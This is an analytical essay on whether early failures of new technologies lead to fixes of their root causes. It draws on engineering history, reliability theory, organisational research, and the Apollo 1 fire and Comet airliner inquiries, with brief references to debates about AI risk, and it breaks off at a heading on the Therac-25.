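# Do early failures of new technologies lead to fixes of their root causes?

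## The claim that early failures lead to fixes, and the steps it needs

When a machine or structure breaks, engineers have long looked for the reason and built the next one differently. Young fields depend on this method most, because their builders have little experience to draw on and things break often. In the nineteenth century, for example, a run of iron railway bridges collapsed in Britain and the United States. People who build and sell artificial intelligence now describe their own setbacks as a stage that any new technology passes through. Whether the comparison should reassure anyone depends on how reliably past failures led to fixes, and on what conditions those fixes required.

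Defenders of the claim have a good argument. Builders in a new field try things nobody has tried before, so they fail often. Each failure gives them information they could hardly have got otherwise, and they have good reason to use it because they don't want to repeat the disaster. A 1986 *Los Angeles Times* review, *Fail-Succeed Paradox Plays a Role in Engineers' Design*, says that after a breakdown, people examine what broke and why, then redesign the weak part so that the breakdown does not happen again.

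The book under review was *To Engineer Is Human* (1985) by Henry Petroski, a civil engineer and historian at Duke University and the best-known defender of the view that engineers learn from failure. Petroski held that the lessons of disasters can advance engineering more than "all the successful machines and structures in the world". His reasoning resembles hypothesis testing. Engineers can conclude little from a bridge that stands, because good steel, light traffic or luck may be holding it up, but when a bridge falls they learn at least one thing not to do. Petroski began thinking about the subject after two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods. A later change hung the lower walkway from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. After the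 collapse, investigators had one well-defined problem to solve, which was much easier than anticipating every way the structure could fail, as the designers would have had to do beforehand.

Alex Groce, a computer scientist who reviewed Petroski's book for other computer scientists, remarked that only software engineers routinely expect to ship products that fail and then fix them based on what goes wrong in use.

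Amy Edmondson, a professor at Harvard Business School, made a version of the argument for managers. In *Strategies for Learning from Failure*, Edmondson (2011) divided failures into preventable ones in routine work, unavoidable ones in complex systems, and "intelligent" ones at the frontier of knowledge, a term she took from Sitkin (1992), *Learning Through Failure*. In *How to Fail Intelligently*, for Big Think, she listed four criteria for an intelligent failure: it happens in new territory, in pursuit of a goal, on the basis of a hypothesis, and at the smallest possible scale. A failure can meet all four criteria even if nobody fixes its cause. Her later book, as quoted in the blog post *Normalizing (the Right Kind of) Experimentation*, treats learning and using the lessons as a "bonus attribute".

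By 2025 executives were applying the idea to AI. Smith (2025), in *Experts say the high failure rate in AI adoption isn't a bug*, reported on a panel where leaders from Microsoft, the venture firm Bloomberg Beta and the start-up Sola responded to an MIT study reporting that about 95% of corporate AI pilots fail to pay off. Karin Klein of Bloomberg Beta asked, "has anybody ever started to ride a bike on the first try?" Jessica Wu of Sola added that large companies' earlier IT projects had succeeded about 10% of the time or less. They may well be right about pilots, which cost a company some money and then stop if they don't pay off, but the panel was not discussing AI systems that had done harm.

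The whole argument depends on builders understanding their system well enough to trace a fault, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025) that today's AI companies do not. According to Psych Safety's summary, Sitkin's own criteria include a similar condition, that the failure must occur in a domain familiar enough for people to learn from it.

### Six terms and a burst hose

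In a block of a hundred rented flats, for example, each flat might have a washing machine connected to the water mains by a rubber hose.

| Term | Meaning | In the block of flats |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An event in which a system does harm or breaks a limit that people set for it | A hose splits while the tenant is at work, and water comes through the ceiling below |
| Near miss | An event that could have done serious harm and, through luck or a last defence, did not | A month earlier a hose split in another flat, but the tenant was at home and closed the tap |
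| Proximate cause | The last event or fault that directly produced the failure | The split in the hose |
| Root cause | A condition whose removal would prevent this failure and others of its kind | The landlord replaces hoses only after they break |
| Local patch | A fix that blocks the particular path the failure took and leaves the condition behind it in place | A new hose on that one machine |
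| Class-level fix | A change that makes the whole kind of failure impossible or rare | A schedule for replacing every hose in the block before it perishes |

If a dishwasher hose splits in a third flat next winter, that is a recurrence, because the root cause is the same. The landlord may sincerely regard it as a new problem because it involves a different appliance.

A root-cause analysis is a structured inquiry that works back from an event to the conditions behind it and recommends changes. The simplest technique is "five whys", in which the investigator keeps asking why of each answer:

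1. Why did water come through the ceiling? The hose upstairs split.
2. Why did it split? The rubber was twelve years old and had perished.
3. Why was such an old hose still in use? Nobody had replaced it.
4. Why had nobody replaced it? The landlord acts on tenants' complaints, and a hose gives them nothing to complain about until it bursts.
5. Why does the landlord rely on complaints? The budget has money for repairs and none for inspections.

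Five is a convention. The method is quick, and its weakness is that it follows a single chain. A fault tree starts from the same event and branches, so that the investigator has to write down everything that must go wrong together (an "and") and everything that would be enough alone (an "or"):

- Water comes through the ceiling, if both of these hold:
  - Water escapes upstairs, through any one of these faults:
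    - the hose splits
    - the hose works loose
    - the machine's filling valve sticks open
  - Nobody and nothing stops it in time, because both of these hold:
    - the tenant is out
    - the supply has no automatic shut-off

The last line never came up in the five whys. It suggests a different remedy, a device on each tap that closes after a set volume of water has passed.

Invented numbers show how much the choice of remedy matters. Suppose that in any year a hose has a 1% chance of splitting and a 0.5% chance of working loose, and that a filling valve has a 0.5% chance of sticking. The "or" means adding these chances, which gives about 2% per machine. The "and" means multiplying by the chance that the tenant is out. If that is one half, a hundred flats have about one flood a year. Replacing only the hose that failed lowers the expected number of floods a year from 1 to 0.995. Replacing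 every hose lowers it to 0.5. Installing shut-off devices that work 19 times in 20 lowers it to 0.05, or one flood in twenty years. A landlord who replaces only the failed hose can truthfully claim to have responded to the incident, but the block is almost as likely to flood as before.

An investigator who stops at the hose recommends a new hose, and one who stops at the budget recommends inspections. A third might blame the building code for not requiring shut-offs. Each answer is correct, and the method doesn't determine which one is the root cause. In practice, people tend to stop at something they have the power and the money to change. Edmondson describes similar layers of causes in NASA's loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* and its seven astronauts in 2003. Investigators found that the first-order cause was a piece of foam that struck the shuttle's leading edge at launch. They also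 found second-order causes, a rigid hierarchy and a preoccupation with schedule that made it hard for engineers to speak up. One could also ask where the schedule came from. This freedom to stop early is one reason to test root-cause analysis itself, as evaluators have done in hospitals.

### Four steps, and a condition over all of them

For a failure to lead to a lasting fix, people have to notice it, find its cause, remove the cause, and keep it removed in later versions and under new conditions.

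Noticing a failure is easy when a bridge collapses, but smaller failures are easy to hide, and staff who expect blame keep quiet about them. When Edmondson asked executives about their organisations' failures, they usually said that 2% to 5% deserved blame but that 70% to 90% were treated as blameworthy. As a doctoral student, Edmondson compared teamwork in hospital units with six months of data on medication errors and found that the better teams had higher error rates (*Right Kind of Wrong*, 2023). A research assistant who knew neither set of results then observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff talked about mistakes. His ranking matched the error rates almost perfectly. The most likely explanation is that the more open units reported more of their errors, though the study could not measure how many errors each unit really made. A low count of failures may therefore mean that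 few occurred or that staff did not report them.

People can also run a trial under conditions so favorable that there are no failures to notice. Edmondson describes a telephone company that tested its new broadband service in a suburb of technically adept customers, with its most expert staff on hand. The pilot went very well, but at the full launch in a large city the company missed 75% of its commitments and had 12,000 late orders.

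Finding the cause of a failure is harder than noticing the failure, and inquiries can get it wrong. A royal commission on Britain's iron bridges published safety requirements in 1849, but according to *To Engineer Is Human*, it blamed the failures on vibration "crystallizing" the iron, when the actual cause was fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under repeated loads. In 1939, the decks of two new suspension bridges, the Bronx-Whitestone in New York and the Deer Isle in Maine, began to roll in the wind. According to *Success Through Failure* (Petroski, 2013), engineers disagreed about both the cause and the remedy, and nobody seems to have feared a collapse. In 1940, the wind twisted the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State apart four months after it opened.

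Even a correct diagnosis may change nothing. Over twenty years, Edmondson studied managers in hospitals, banks, drug companies, NASA's shuttle programme and other organisations. The managers wanted to learn, and some spent many hours on reviews after things went wrong. She saw these efforts lead to no real change "time after time", and called organisations that learn well from failure "extraordinarily rare". This is her judgement from her own fieldwork, not a measured rate, but she generally views failure favourably.

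Petroski's favourite story concerns the fourth step, keeping the cause removed. According to his *Design as Obviating Failure*, John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied suspension bridges that wind had destroyed and published a paper about them in 1841. He then built with heavy decks, stiffening trusses and diagonal stay cables, and his 1850s suspension bridge at Niagara carried railway trains, which leading British engineers had thought impossible. His successors saw only that such bridges stood. The Williamsburg Bridge of 1903 had no stays. The George Washington Bridge of 1931 had neither stays nor a stiffening truss, and only its enormous weight kept it still. Tacoma Narrows also lacked both, and it was narrow and light. Its collapse led engineers to test their designs in wind tunnels, a class-level fix that came about a century after Roebling's paper.

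Petroski thought this pattern was general. After an accident, designers raise the factor of safety, which is the ratio between the load a structure can bear and the load they expect it to carry. After years without accidents, the margin looks wasteful and they lower it again, until another structure fails. In an interview with Faith & Leadership, he cited a major bridge failure about every thirty years, roughly the length of an engineer's career, and suggested that knowledge is lost when engineers retire. The thirty-year interval is weak evidence because it rests on only about five failures over a century and a half, but the mechanism is plausible without it.

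All four steps require the failure to be survivable, meaning that somebody is left with the means to investigate and rebuild. The shipping industry survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, though most of the people on board did not. Petroski argues that the sinking benefited later passengers, because without it rival lines would have built larger versions of the ship with fewer lifeboats. Klein's bicycle example also meets the condition, since a learner falls from a low height and can get back on. Edmondson includes the condition in her definition by asking for failures to be as small as possible, but people who work with a new technology can't always choose how large a failure will be.

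If each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time, all four succeed in about 41% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41). For all four to succeed 80% of the time, each would have to succeed about 95% of the time. These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured the four rates for technology in general. The steps need not be independent for the 41% to hold, as long as 80% means the share of failures that pass each step after passing the ones before it. If 80% is instead each step's success rate across all failures, the total depends on how the successes overlap. An organisation that is good at one step is probably good at the others, which could raise the total to as much as 80%. The total could also be as low as 20%, if each unsuccessful case failed at only one step.

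Repeated failures also make a lasting fix more likely. With a 41% chance at each try, and if the tries are independent, the chance of a lasting fix is 65% after two failures from the same root cause and 79% after three. But each further try requires another incident, so we can rely on repetition only where incidents do little harm.

If 41% of failures led to root-cause fixes, people would often learn from failures, but failures wouldn't reliably lead to such fixes. People move from the first claim to the second without noticing, yet calling an early disaster a step towards safety requires the second. Petroski's bridge examples show that people often learn, but they can't show how often. His books consist largely of extended anecdotes, as Groce observes, and an author picks anecdotes for their lessons. A test of reliability has to count all the failures of some kind over some period, including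 those after which someone only replaced the broken part.

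## Theory: when trial and error makes a system safer

Even if every failure led to a fix, a system would not become safe at once. Software engineers have calculated how fast its failure rate could fall as they find and remove faults, a process they call reliability growth. The calculation starts from ideal assumptions, and dropping them one at a time shows how much the view that failures make systems safer depends on each.

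### The ideal case

In 1996 Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived an upper limit on the failure rate of a program that has run for t hours. They make three assumptions. People use the program in the same way throughout, so each fault keeps a constant failure rate r. Removing one fault doesn't affect the others. Engineers correct every fault the first time it causes a failure. The derivation then goes as follows:

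1. A fault with rate r gets through t hours without causing a failure, and so is still in the program, with probability e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718.
2. A fault can cause trouble only if it is still there, so its expected contribution to the failure rate at time t is r·e^(−rt).
3. This contribution is largest where its derivative with respect to r, which is (1 − rt)·e^(−rt), equals zero. That happens at r = 1/t.
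4. Putting r = 1/t back in gives 1/(et). No single fault can contribute more than this, whatever its rate, so N faults together contribute at most N/(et).

Some values for t = 1,000 hours show why the maximum lies in the middle.

| Average time between failures from this fault | Chance that it is still there after 1,000 hours | Expected contribution (failures per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | practically zero | practically zero |
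| 100 hours | 0.005% | 0.0000005 |
| 1,000 hours | 37% | 0.00037 |
| 10,000 hours | 90% | 0.00009 |
| 100,000 hours | 99% | 0.00001 |

In the long run, frequent faults do little harm because engineers have already found them. Almost all very rare faults remain, but they seldom cause a failure.

A program that starts with 100 faults therefore has, after 1,000 hours, an expected failure rate of at most 100/(2.718 × 1,000), or about 0.037 failures an hour, which is one every 27 hours. The rate reaches this limit only if each of the 100 faults causes a failure about once in 1,000 hours. Faults usually differ far more than that. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if their rates are spread evenly over five powers of ten, the true failure rate is about a quarter of the limit.

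The limit halves each time the hours of use double. To bring it down to one failure in 10,000 hours, the same program would need about 368,000 hours of use. A single machine would take 42 years to run that long, and a thousand machines would take 15 days, provided all their users report to the same engineers. Trial and error therefore suits products that exist in many copies and are used heavily, which is one reason people so often cite aviation's record.

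Bishop and Bloomfield compared their limit with failure records from real programs. In an experiment with three programs that had 31 faults between them, most of the times to failure were longer than the limit, and the one that fell far short came from a fault that a correction had introduced. In a type of telephone exchange called Tropico-R, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the limit. It dropped after long use, apparently because different settings at newly installed sites triggered faults that had not appeared at earlier ones. These comparisons somewhat favor the theory, because Bishop and Bloomfield based N on faults that people had already found, whereas anyone making a forecast has to estimate it beforehand, for example from the length of the code. They also point out that much of their data comes from high-volume industrial systems, where their assumptions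 are most likely to hold.

In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball independently derived nearly the same law using mathematics from thermodynamics. In their law, the failure rate of a large program falls as k/t, where k is a constant and t is the testing time. To run for 10,000 hours between failures, a program therefore needs at least about 10,000 hours of testing. They also prove what they call a version of Murphy's law, that debugging removes only as many faults as it must for the program to pass its tests. Some of the remaining faults may cause failures when people start using the program differently. In their experience as developers, a new tester often found important faults quite quickly in a program that another team had finished testing.

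### The faults that stay behind

Edward Adams of IBM measured how rarely the remaining faults can cause failures. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), he estimated each fault's failure rate from design errors that customers had reported, from 1975 through 1980 according to Ladkin (2005). *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports his finding that about a third of the faults in some large systems caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. A customer with one machine would probably never encounter such a fault, but across 5,000 running machines it would cause an error about once a year.

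A small share of the faults caused most of the failures that users met, so Adams concluded that removing those few faults early brought most of the benefit. After a program had some hundreds of months of use, he thought the typical user did better to install most fixes only after running into the problem, partly because a fix could introduce new errors. The evidence is old, and Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the data set tiny, but it remains one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. IBM had this information because it charged by machine usage.

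A count of faults can badly mislead without a record of use. In *Software metrics*, Fenton and Neil (1999) describe two releases of a large commercial system with many hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that later gave users almost no trouble. Testers had probably worked hardest on those modules and removed their faults, but nobody had recorded how much testing each module received. The same difficulty arises at the step of noticing failures, as with Edmondson's hospital teams, where the better units had higher error counts.

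### Dropping the assumptions

Bishop and Bloomfield assume that engineers always correct the fault behind a failure. Suppose instead that a failure leads to a true fix only with probability p, because sometimes nobody reports it, the investigators pick the wrong cause, or the repair is only a local patch. Engineers then remove the fault at rate pr instead of r. The fault's expected contribution to the failure rate becomes r·e^(−prt), which is at most 1/(ept), and the limit for the whole program becomes N/(ept). With p = 0.2, the limit after 1,000 hours rises from 0.037 to about 0.18 failures an hour. If p is the 41% chance that four steps all succeed when each has an 80% success rate, the limit is about 0.09. Bishop and Bloomfield get the same result in another form, in which the limit is d times higher if engineers need d failures to diagnose each fault.

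The failure rate still falls in proportion to the hours of use. Poor learners eventually lower it too, but they suffer five failures for each fault instead of one.

Even this assumes that the tries are independent, and they may not be. If engineers can eventually understand every fault, a p of 0.2 only slows them down. If they instead understand 20 of the 100 faults the first time each causes a failure and can never understand the other 80, the average success rate at the first failure is the same, but later failures don't help them fix the rest. If each of those 80 faults causes a failure once in 1,000 hours, the program will keep failing 0.08 times an hour for as long as anyone runs it.

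Fixes can also introduce faults. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that this matters little over long periods, because engineers will find the new faults the same way they found the old ones. This holds only if fixes add fewer faults than they remove. If each fix adds half a fault on average, engineers who start with 100 faults have to clear 200 in all (100 + 50 + 25 and so on). With 0.9 new faults per fix they have to clear 1,000, and with one per fix they never finish. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence, again from Adams, that after a long history of fixes some large systems do approach the point where another fix is as likely to make the program worse as better. Mechanical engineers have the same problem, since reinforcing one part of a structure can shift the strain to another part that wasn't designed to bear it.

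Replacing the system has a larger effect. If developers replace the program every 100 hours with an entirely new one that has 100 faults of its own, the limit on the failure rate at the end of each cycle is 100/(2.718 × 100), or about 0.37 failures an hour. The limit is the same at the end of the hundredth cycle as at the end of the first. The developers may have fixed thousands of faults by then, but those fixes don't lower the limit because they were made to programs that are no longer used.

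In practice, a new version usually keeps something from the one before it. If each new version keeps all the earlier fixes and adds only 10 new faults, the limit after 1,000 hours is about 0.14. Almost three quarters of that comes from faults that newer versions introduced, even though these are fewer than the original faults. So people can learn steadily from failures and still see little improvement if they keep changing the system faster than use can expose the new faults.

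A change in how people use the system has much the same effect as new code. Bishop and Bloomfield consider a program with several modes of use, which people adopt one after another. Each time users move to a new mode, the relevant hours of experience reset to zero and the failure rate jumps. Over a long period these jumps average out, as long as people eventually stop finding new uses.

Finally, some faults may leave nobody able to repair the system after they first occur. Suppose one of the 100 faults is of this kind and occurs on average once in 10,000 hours. The chance that it occurs is about 10% within 1,000 hours and about 63% within 10,000 hours. Correcting the other 99 faults does not change those odds, but engineers who do so see fewer and fewer failures and may take this as a sign that the danger has passed. Several writers on AI fear a failure that nobody would survive, and therefore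 believe that the first critical try has to succeed.

### What a record without failures is worth

When a failure would be too harmful to learn from by letting it happen, people want to show beforehand that it is extremely unlikely. Littlewood and Strigini examined how far this is possible. Their standard example is the requirement that certain equipment in civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This requirement is less strict than it looks, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life.

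Debugging improves reliability slowly. In tests of a command and control system, the average time to the next failure was 289 units when testers had seen 40 failures, and 1,054 units when they had seen 130. Reliability had increased less than fourfold, while total testing time had grown almost twelvefold.

They then consider the best case, a test with no failures. For an observer with no other knowledge of the system, the chance that it will run for another t hours after s hours without failing is s/(s + t). After 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. The observer would have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before it had an even chance of lasting another billion.

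Bridge builders often know a great deal beforehand. They understand the loads, and they can build for heavier ones than the bridge will ever carry. Software developers can't add a similar margin, because software fails when it receives an odd combination of inputs, not when some quantity gets too large. Their track record also helps less than one would expect. If a method has produced a good enough system in all of n projects, and nothing else is known, the chance that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore give a 92% chance that the next system will be good enough, which is poor support for a claim that it will fail only once in a billion hours.

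In the newsletter article *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier work and judged that its basic message still held. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the doubt was now whether the test equipment recognised every failure. They stressed that they had never named a fixed limit for all systems, although some who cited them had claimed they did. They also complained that the industry had missed twenty years of chances to learn which of its safety practices work. For instance, nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" about a program turned out to be false.

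This applies to removing the cause of a failure as much as to safety before launch. Engineers know within days whether a fix for a frequent fault worked, but they may not find out within their careers whether they have fixed a failure that occurs once in twenty years.

### Organisations and the chance of a fix

Social scientists have argued for decades, mostly from case studies, about how high p can be in real organisations.

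The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the broadest case for trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people are less safe under a rule he called "trial without error", which forbids anyone to try something new until they can show that it will do no harm. The same technologies bring both dangers and protection, so a society that bans one to avoid its dangers also loses its protection. Nobody can foresee most dangers, and a society that spends its money guarding against the wrong ones has less left when the real one arrives. He preferred many small trials by independent people, which reveal dangers while they are still small, together with what he called resilience, the ability to cope with surprises and recover. He still favored prevention where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it.

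Wildavsky's argument is strongest where small trials reveal the dangers of the full-scale system. They don't always, as Edmondson's telephone company discovered when it moved from a friendly suburb to a large city. The argument also depends on people being able to act on what they learn from a trial, and David Collingridge had given a reason to doubt this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify the change. By the time the harms are plain, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive, which means that p in the formula falls as t rises.

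Leaded petrol followed this course. It went on sale in 1923, and some doctors warned against it almost at once. The evidence of harm to the general public took decades to build up, and by then refineries and car engines relied on lead. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they can detect quickly and correct cheaply, and to keep alternatives available, rather than wait until they can predict everything. Wildavsky could have accepted most of that advice, but the two differ on how often an unregulated market will follow it.

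The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that experience could make certain systems safe. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, describes systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another too fast for anyone to step in. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, such as a nuclear plant, small faults will sooner or later combine into a disaster that no one anticipated. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

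His argument amounts to a claim about N. In a system of 100 parts, engineers can inspect each part, but there are 4,950 possible pairs of parts and 161,700 possible groups of three. If one pair in a hundred is dangerous, the system has about fifty faults from pairs alone, and an accident usually reveals only one. Adding a safety device creates another hundred pairs. An investigation that blames the operator removes no faults, and Perrow thought most investigations did this.

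Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to contradict him. Aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and some nuclear plants do dangerous and complicated work every day with very few serious accidents. The researchers found leaders who put safety first, backups for people as well as equipment, constant training, and junior staff with the authority to stop an operation. In an often retold story, a sailor on a carrier reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The commander diverted the aircraft in the air until the crew found the tool, and the next day praised the sailor in front of the crew. Such organisations cannot wait for a disaster to learn from, so they learn from small mistakes, which keeps p high where failures do little harm.

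Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) against the American handling of nuclear weapons. This case favoured the Berkeley group's view, because the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and no accidental nuclear war had occurred. But in the archives Sagan found a long series of near misses. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence of an air defence centre. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm connected to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

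Backup safety measures caused some of the danger. In January 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland while monitoring the early-warning radar there. If it had hit the radar station, commanders in the United States could have mistaken the loss of contact for a Soviet attack. Sagan also found that the military services often learned little from such events. Officers kept them secret, played them down in reports to their superiors, or blamed someone of low rank.

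Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. La Porte objected that his group had described how certain organisations worked and had never claimed that good organisation could rule out accidents. Neither Sagan's cases nor the absence of a catastrophe can settle how likely one was. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone who knows only that forty years have passed without an accidental nuclear war would put the chance of forty more at 50%. Sagan's cases are better evidence on the narrower question of p, because even an organisation with strong motives to learn from near misses often failed to do so.

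*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways organisations can learn when serious failures are this rare. They can study a single event in great detail and from many points of view, and they can also study events that almost happened or are only imagined, such as near collisions and simulated accidents. Both methods can mislead. A near collision between two aircraft shows both that the system came close to disaster and that it avoided one, and people tend to draw whichever lesson they already believed. The paper therefore distinguishes reliable learning, in which everyone comes to share an account of what happened, from valid learning, in which the account enables them to predict and control what happens next. An inquiry can produce a shared account that doesn't help anyone predict or control what happens next, as the royal commission on iron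 bridges did if its engineers agreed about crystallised iron.

Even a valid explanation may stop short of the root cause. The management scholar Chris Argyris compared most organisational learning to a thermostat, which switches the heating on whenever a room falls below the set temperature. He called this single-loop learning. In double-loop learning, people also ask whether the set temperature is right. The landlord who replaces a burst hose is doing the first kind. To do the second, he would have to question his own policy of waiting for complaints. Argyris found that managers rarely question policies in this way, because the policies are usually their own or their superiors', and raising the subject embarrasses somebody. People learn to avoid the subject, and then to avoid mentioning that they are avoiding it. His evidence comes largely from companies he advised, so it is a better guide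 to how this avoidance works than to how common it is.

### The conditions for learning

These writers disagree more about how often organisations learn from failure than about what such learning requires. Their work and the calculations together imply the following conditions.

- For people to notice failures, the system needs many hours of use in conditions like those it will later face, and the people who see something go wrong must be willing to report it. Rare faults need many copies and shared reports.
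- Finding the cause takes a system simple enough for investigators to trace how its parts affected one another. If some faults stay beyond their understanding, repeated failures won't help.
- To remove the cause, builders need to be able to change the system at a cost they will accept, and staff need permission to question goals and budgets. Each fix must also bring in, on average, clearly less than one new fault.
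- The cause stays removed only if new versions inherit the old fixes, and if builders add new faults and new uses more slowly than experience exposes them.
- At every step, the people and institutions that have to learn must survive the failure. Where they might not, near misses and smaller failures have to teach them first, which works only if these have the same causes as the failure they fear.

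## Accident investigations: when the first failure was enough and when it was not

Inquiries into famous accidents record what people knew after a first failure, what they changed and what happened next. In most of the cases below, a second disaster followed because people missed the cause, removed it too late or let it come back. The Apollo 1 fire is the main exception.

### A fire whose spark nobody identified

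On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch on the pad in Florida when their cabin caught fire. NASA had filled it with pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure. According to the Apollo 204 Review Board's *Investigation and Analyses*, the cabin burst about 15 seconds after the crew reported the fire, and its atmosphere was lethal about 11 seconds after that. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut. Flames blocked the way to the valve that vented the cabin, but the Board estimated that opening it would have delayed the burst by less than a second.

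About 1,500 people supported the inquiry, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history. Investigators removed more than 1,000 items from the burnt module, using a second module to work out how to take out selected parts, and examined individual wires under magnification. Radio data showed an electrical disturbance about nine seconds before the crew's report, and the wiring had marks from several electrical arcs. Even so, the Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* do not identify a single ignition source with certainty. The Board thought the most probable source was an arc near the floor on the left side. It added, in a passage quoted in *Moonport*, another NASA history, that the original fault would most likely never be identified.

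Popular accounts often state the cause with more certainty than the Board did. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares use the fire in an argument about AI and write that engineers could figure out "exactly what went wrong". Their footnote gives only a probable cause, a chafed wire near a leaky coolant pipe, which is closer to what the Board knew.

The engineers could make the cabin safer without finding the spark because a fire needs an ignition source, fuel and oxygen. A fault tree joins these with an AND gate, so removing any one of them prevents the fire. Before the accident, NASA had relied on removing ignition sources. According to a congressional committee's account published by NASA, officials believed they had eliminated all of them. They therefore did not class the test as hazardous, and no fire or rescue team stood by.

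The Board addressed the other two, and the crew's means of escape, by telling NASA to severely restrict flammable material, make the hatch quicker to open, and keep studying a cabin atmosphere diluted with another gas. Engineers had closely reproduced the real fire by burning a full-scale mock-up, so they could test the remedy by burning a mock-up of the new cabin before putting anyone in it.

After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA replaced most of the flammable materials in the cabin and fitted an outward-opening hatch that the crew could open within seconds. It also filled the cabin with 60% oxygen and 40% nitrogen while the spacecraft was on the launch pad. No later Apollo crew suffered a cabin fire.

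In April 1970 an oxygen tank on Apollo 13 exploded on the way to the Moon. A review board later concluded that damaged wiring had probably ignited its own insulation in the tank's high-pressure oxygen. NASA had already separated these hazards in the spacecraft's cabin, but not in the tank.

### The Comet and the missing diagnosis

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. It flew about twice as high as other airliners, and the pressure difference across its cabin wall was about 50% greater than usual. De Havilland knew it was going beyond past experience and tested the cabin to twice its working pressure, well above what the rules required.

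De Havilland saw the fatal weakness before the accidents, in 1953, when it repeatedly pressurised a test section of the Comet's cabin and the skin cracked at the corner of a window after 18,000 cycles. The section outlasted every aircraft in service partly because the company had already used it for overpressure tests, which had permanently stretched the metal around the window corners and so relieved the stress there. The company's chief structural engineer knew this could happen, but thought 18,000 cycles was comfortably more than the Comet's intended life of about 10,000 flights, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). The court considered his view reasonable for the time.

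On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet passenger flights and set up a committee of engineers. The committee did not know the cause, so it listed every possibility it could think of, including vibrating control surfaces, wing fatigue and engine fire, and engineers made many modifications. They put steel plates around the turbines, although no turbine blade in that type of engine was known to have failed. Nobody strengthened the cabin against fatigue, because the earlier test of 18,000 cycles seemed to have shown that it was strong enough.

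The board advising the minister acknowledged that nobody had found the cause, but recommended a return to service because "everything humanly possible" had been done. The manufacturer received the wrecked Comet's engines on 21 March, and passenger flights resumed two days later. On 8 April a second Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

Apollo's engineers also fixed a danger without finding what had ignited the fire, but they knew which conditions had made it deadly and could set test fires to check their fixes. The Comet committee had a list of guesses about the cause and no test that could show whether the list left out the real one.

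After the second loss, the minister withdrew the Comet's certificate, and Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment took over the investigation. Its engineers put a whole Comet cabin in a tank of water, filled the cabin with water, and pumped more in and out to imitate flights. If they had used air, the cabin would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed most of the evidence. The cabin had already made 1,230 flights, and it split from the corner of a window after the equivalent of another 1,830.

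This did not convince everyone at once. The Elba aircraft had made only 1,290 flights and the Naples aircraft 900. Mr. Tye, the chief technical officer of the board that certified British aircraft, argued that two such early failures were improbable if 3,000 flights was a fair average life. The investigators replied that structures built to the same drawings could differ in fatigue life by a factor of nine, and the lives of these three aircraft differed by a factor of little more than three. The wreckage provided better evidence. An Italian fishing boat brought up part of the cabin roof with signs of fatigue at a window corner, and marks on the wing showed that pieces of the cabin had hit it while the wing was still whole. The court concluded that fatigue had burst the cabin at Elba. Little of the Naples aircraft could be raised from about 3,300 feet of water, so the cause of that crash could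 only be inferred.

In November 1954 Sir Arnold Hall, who led the investigation, said the Comet needed only a thicker skin and some strengthening, according to *"Slight" Changes Needed*, a newspaper report in the archive Papers Past. But the government told Parliament that the Comet I could not return to airline use without extensive and costly modifications (Hansard, 1955). A redesigned version, the Comet 4, began commercial flights in 1958.

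British regulations also applied the lesson to airliners in general. From 1956 they required a fatigue test on a complete cabin not previously used for strength tests, according to the FAA case study *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. This did not end fatigue failures in airliners. In 1988 part of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that had made almost 90,000 flights, and a flight attendant died.

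### The Therac-25 and the confident wrong diagnosis

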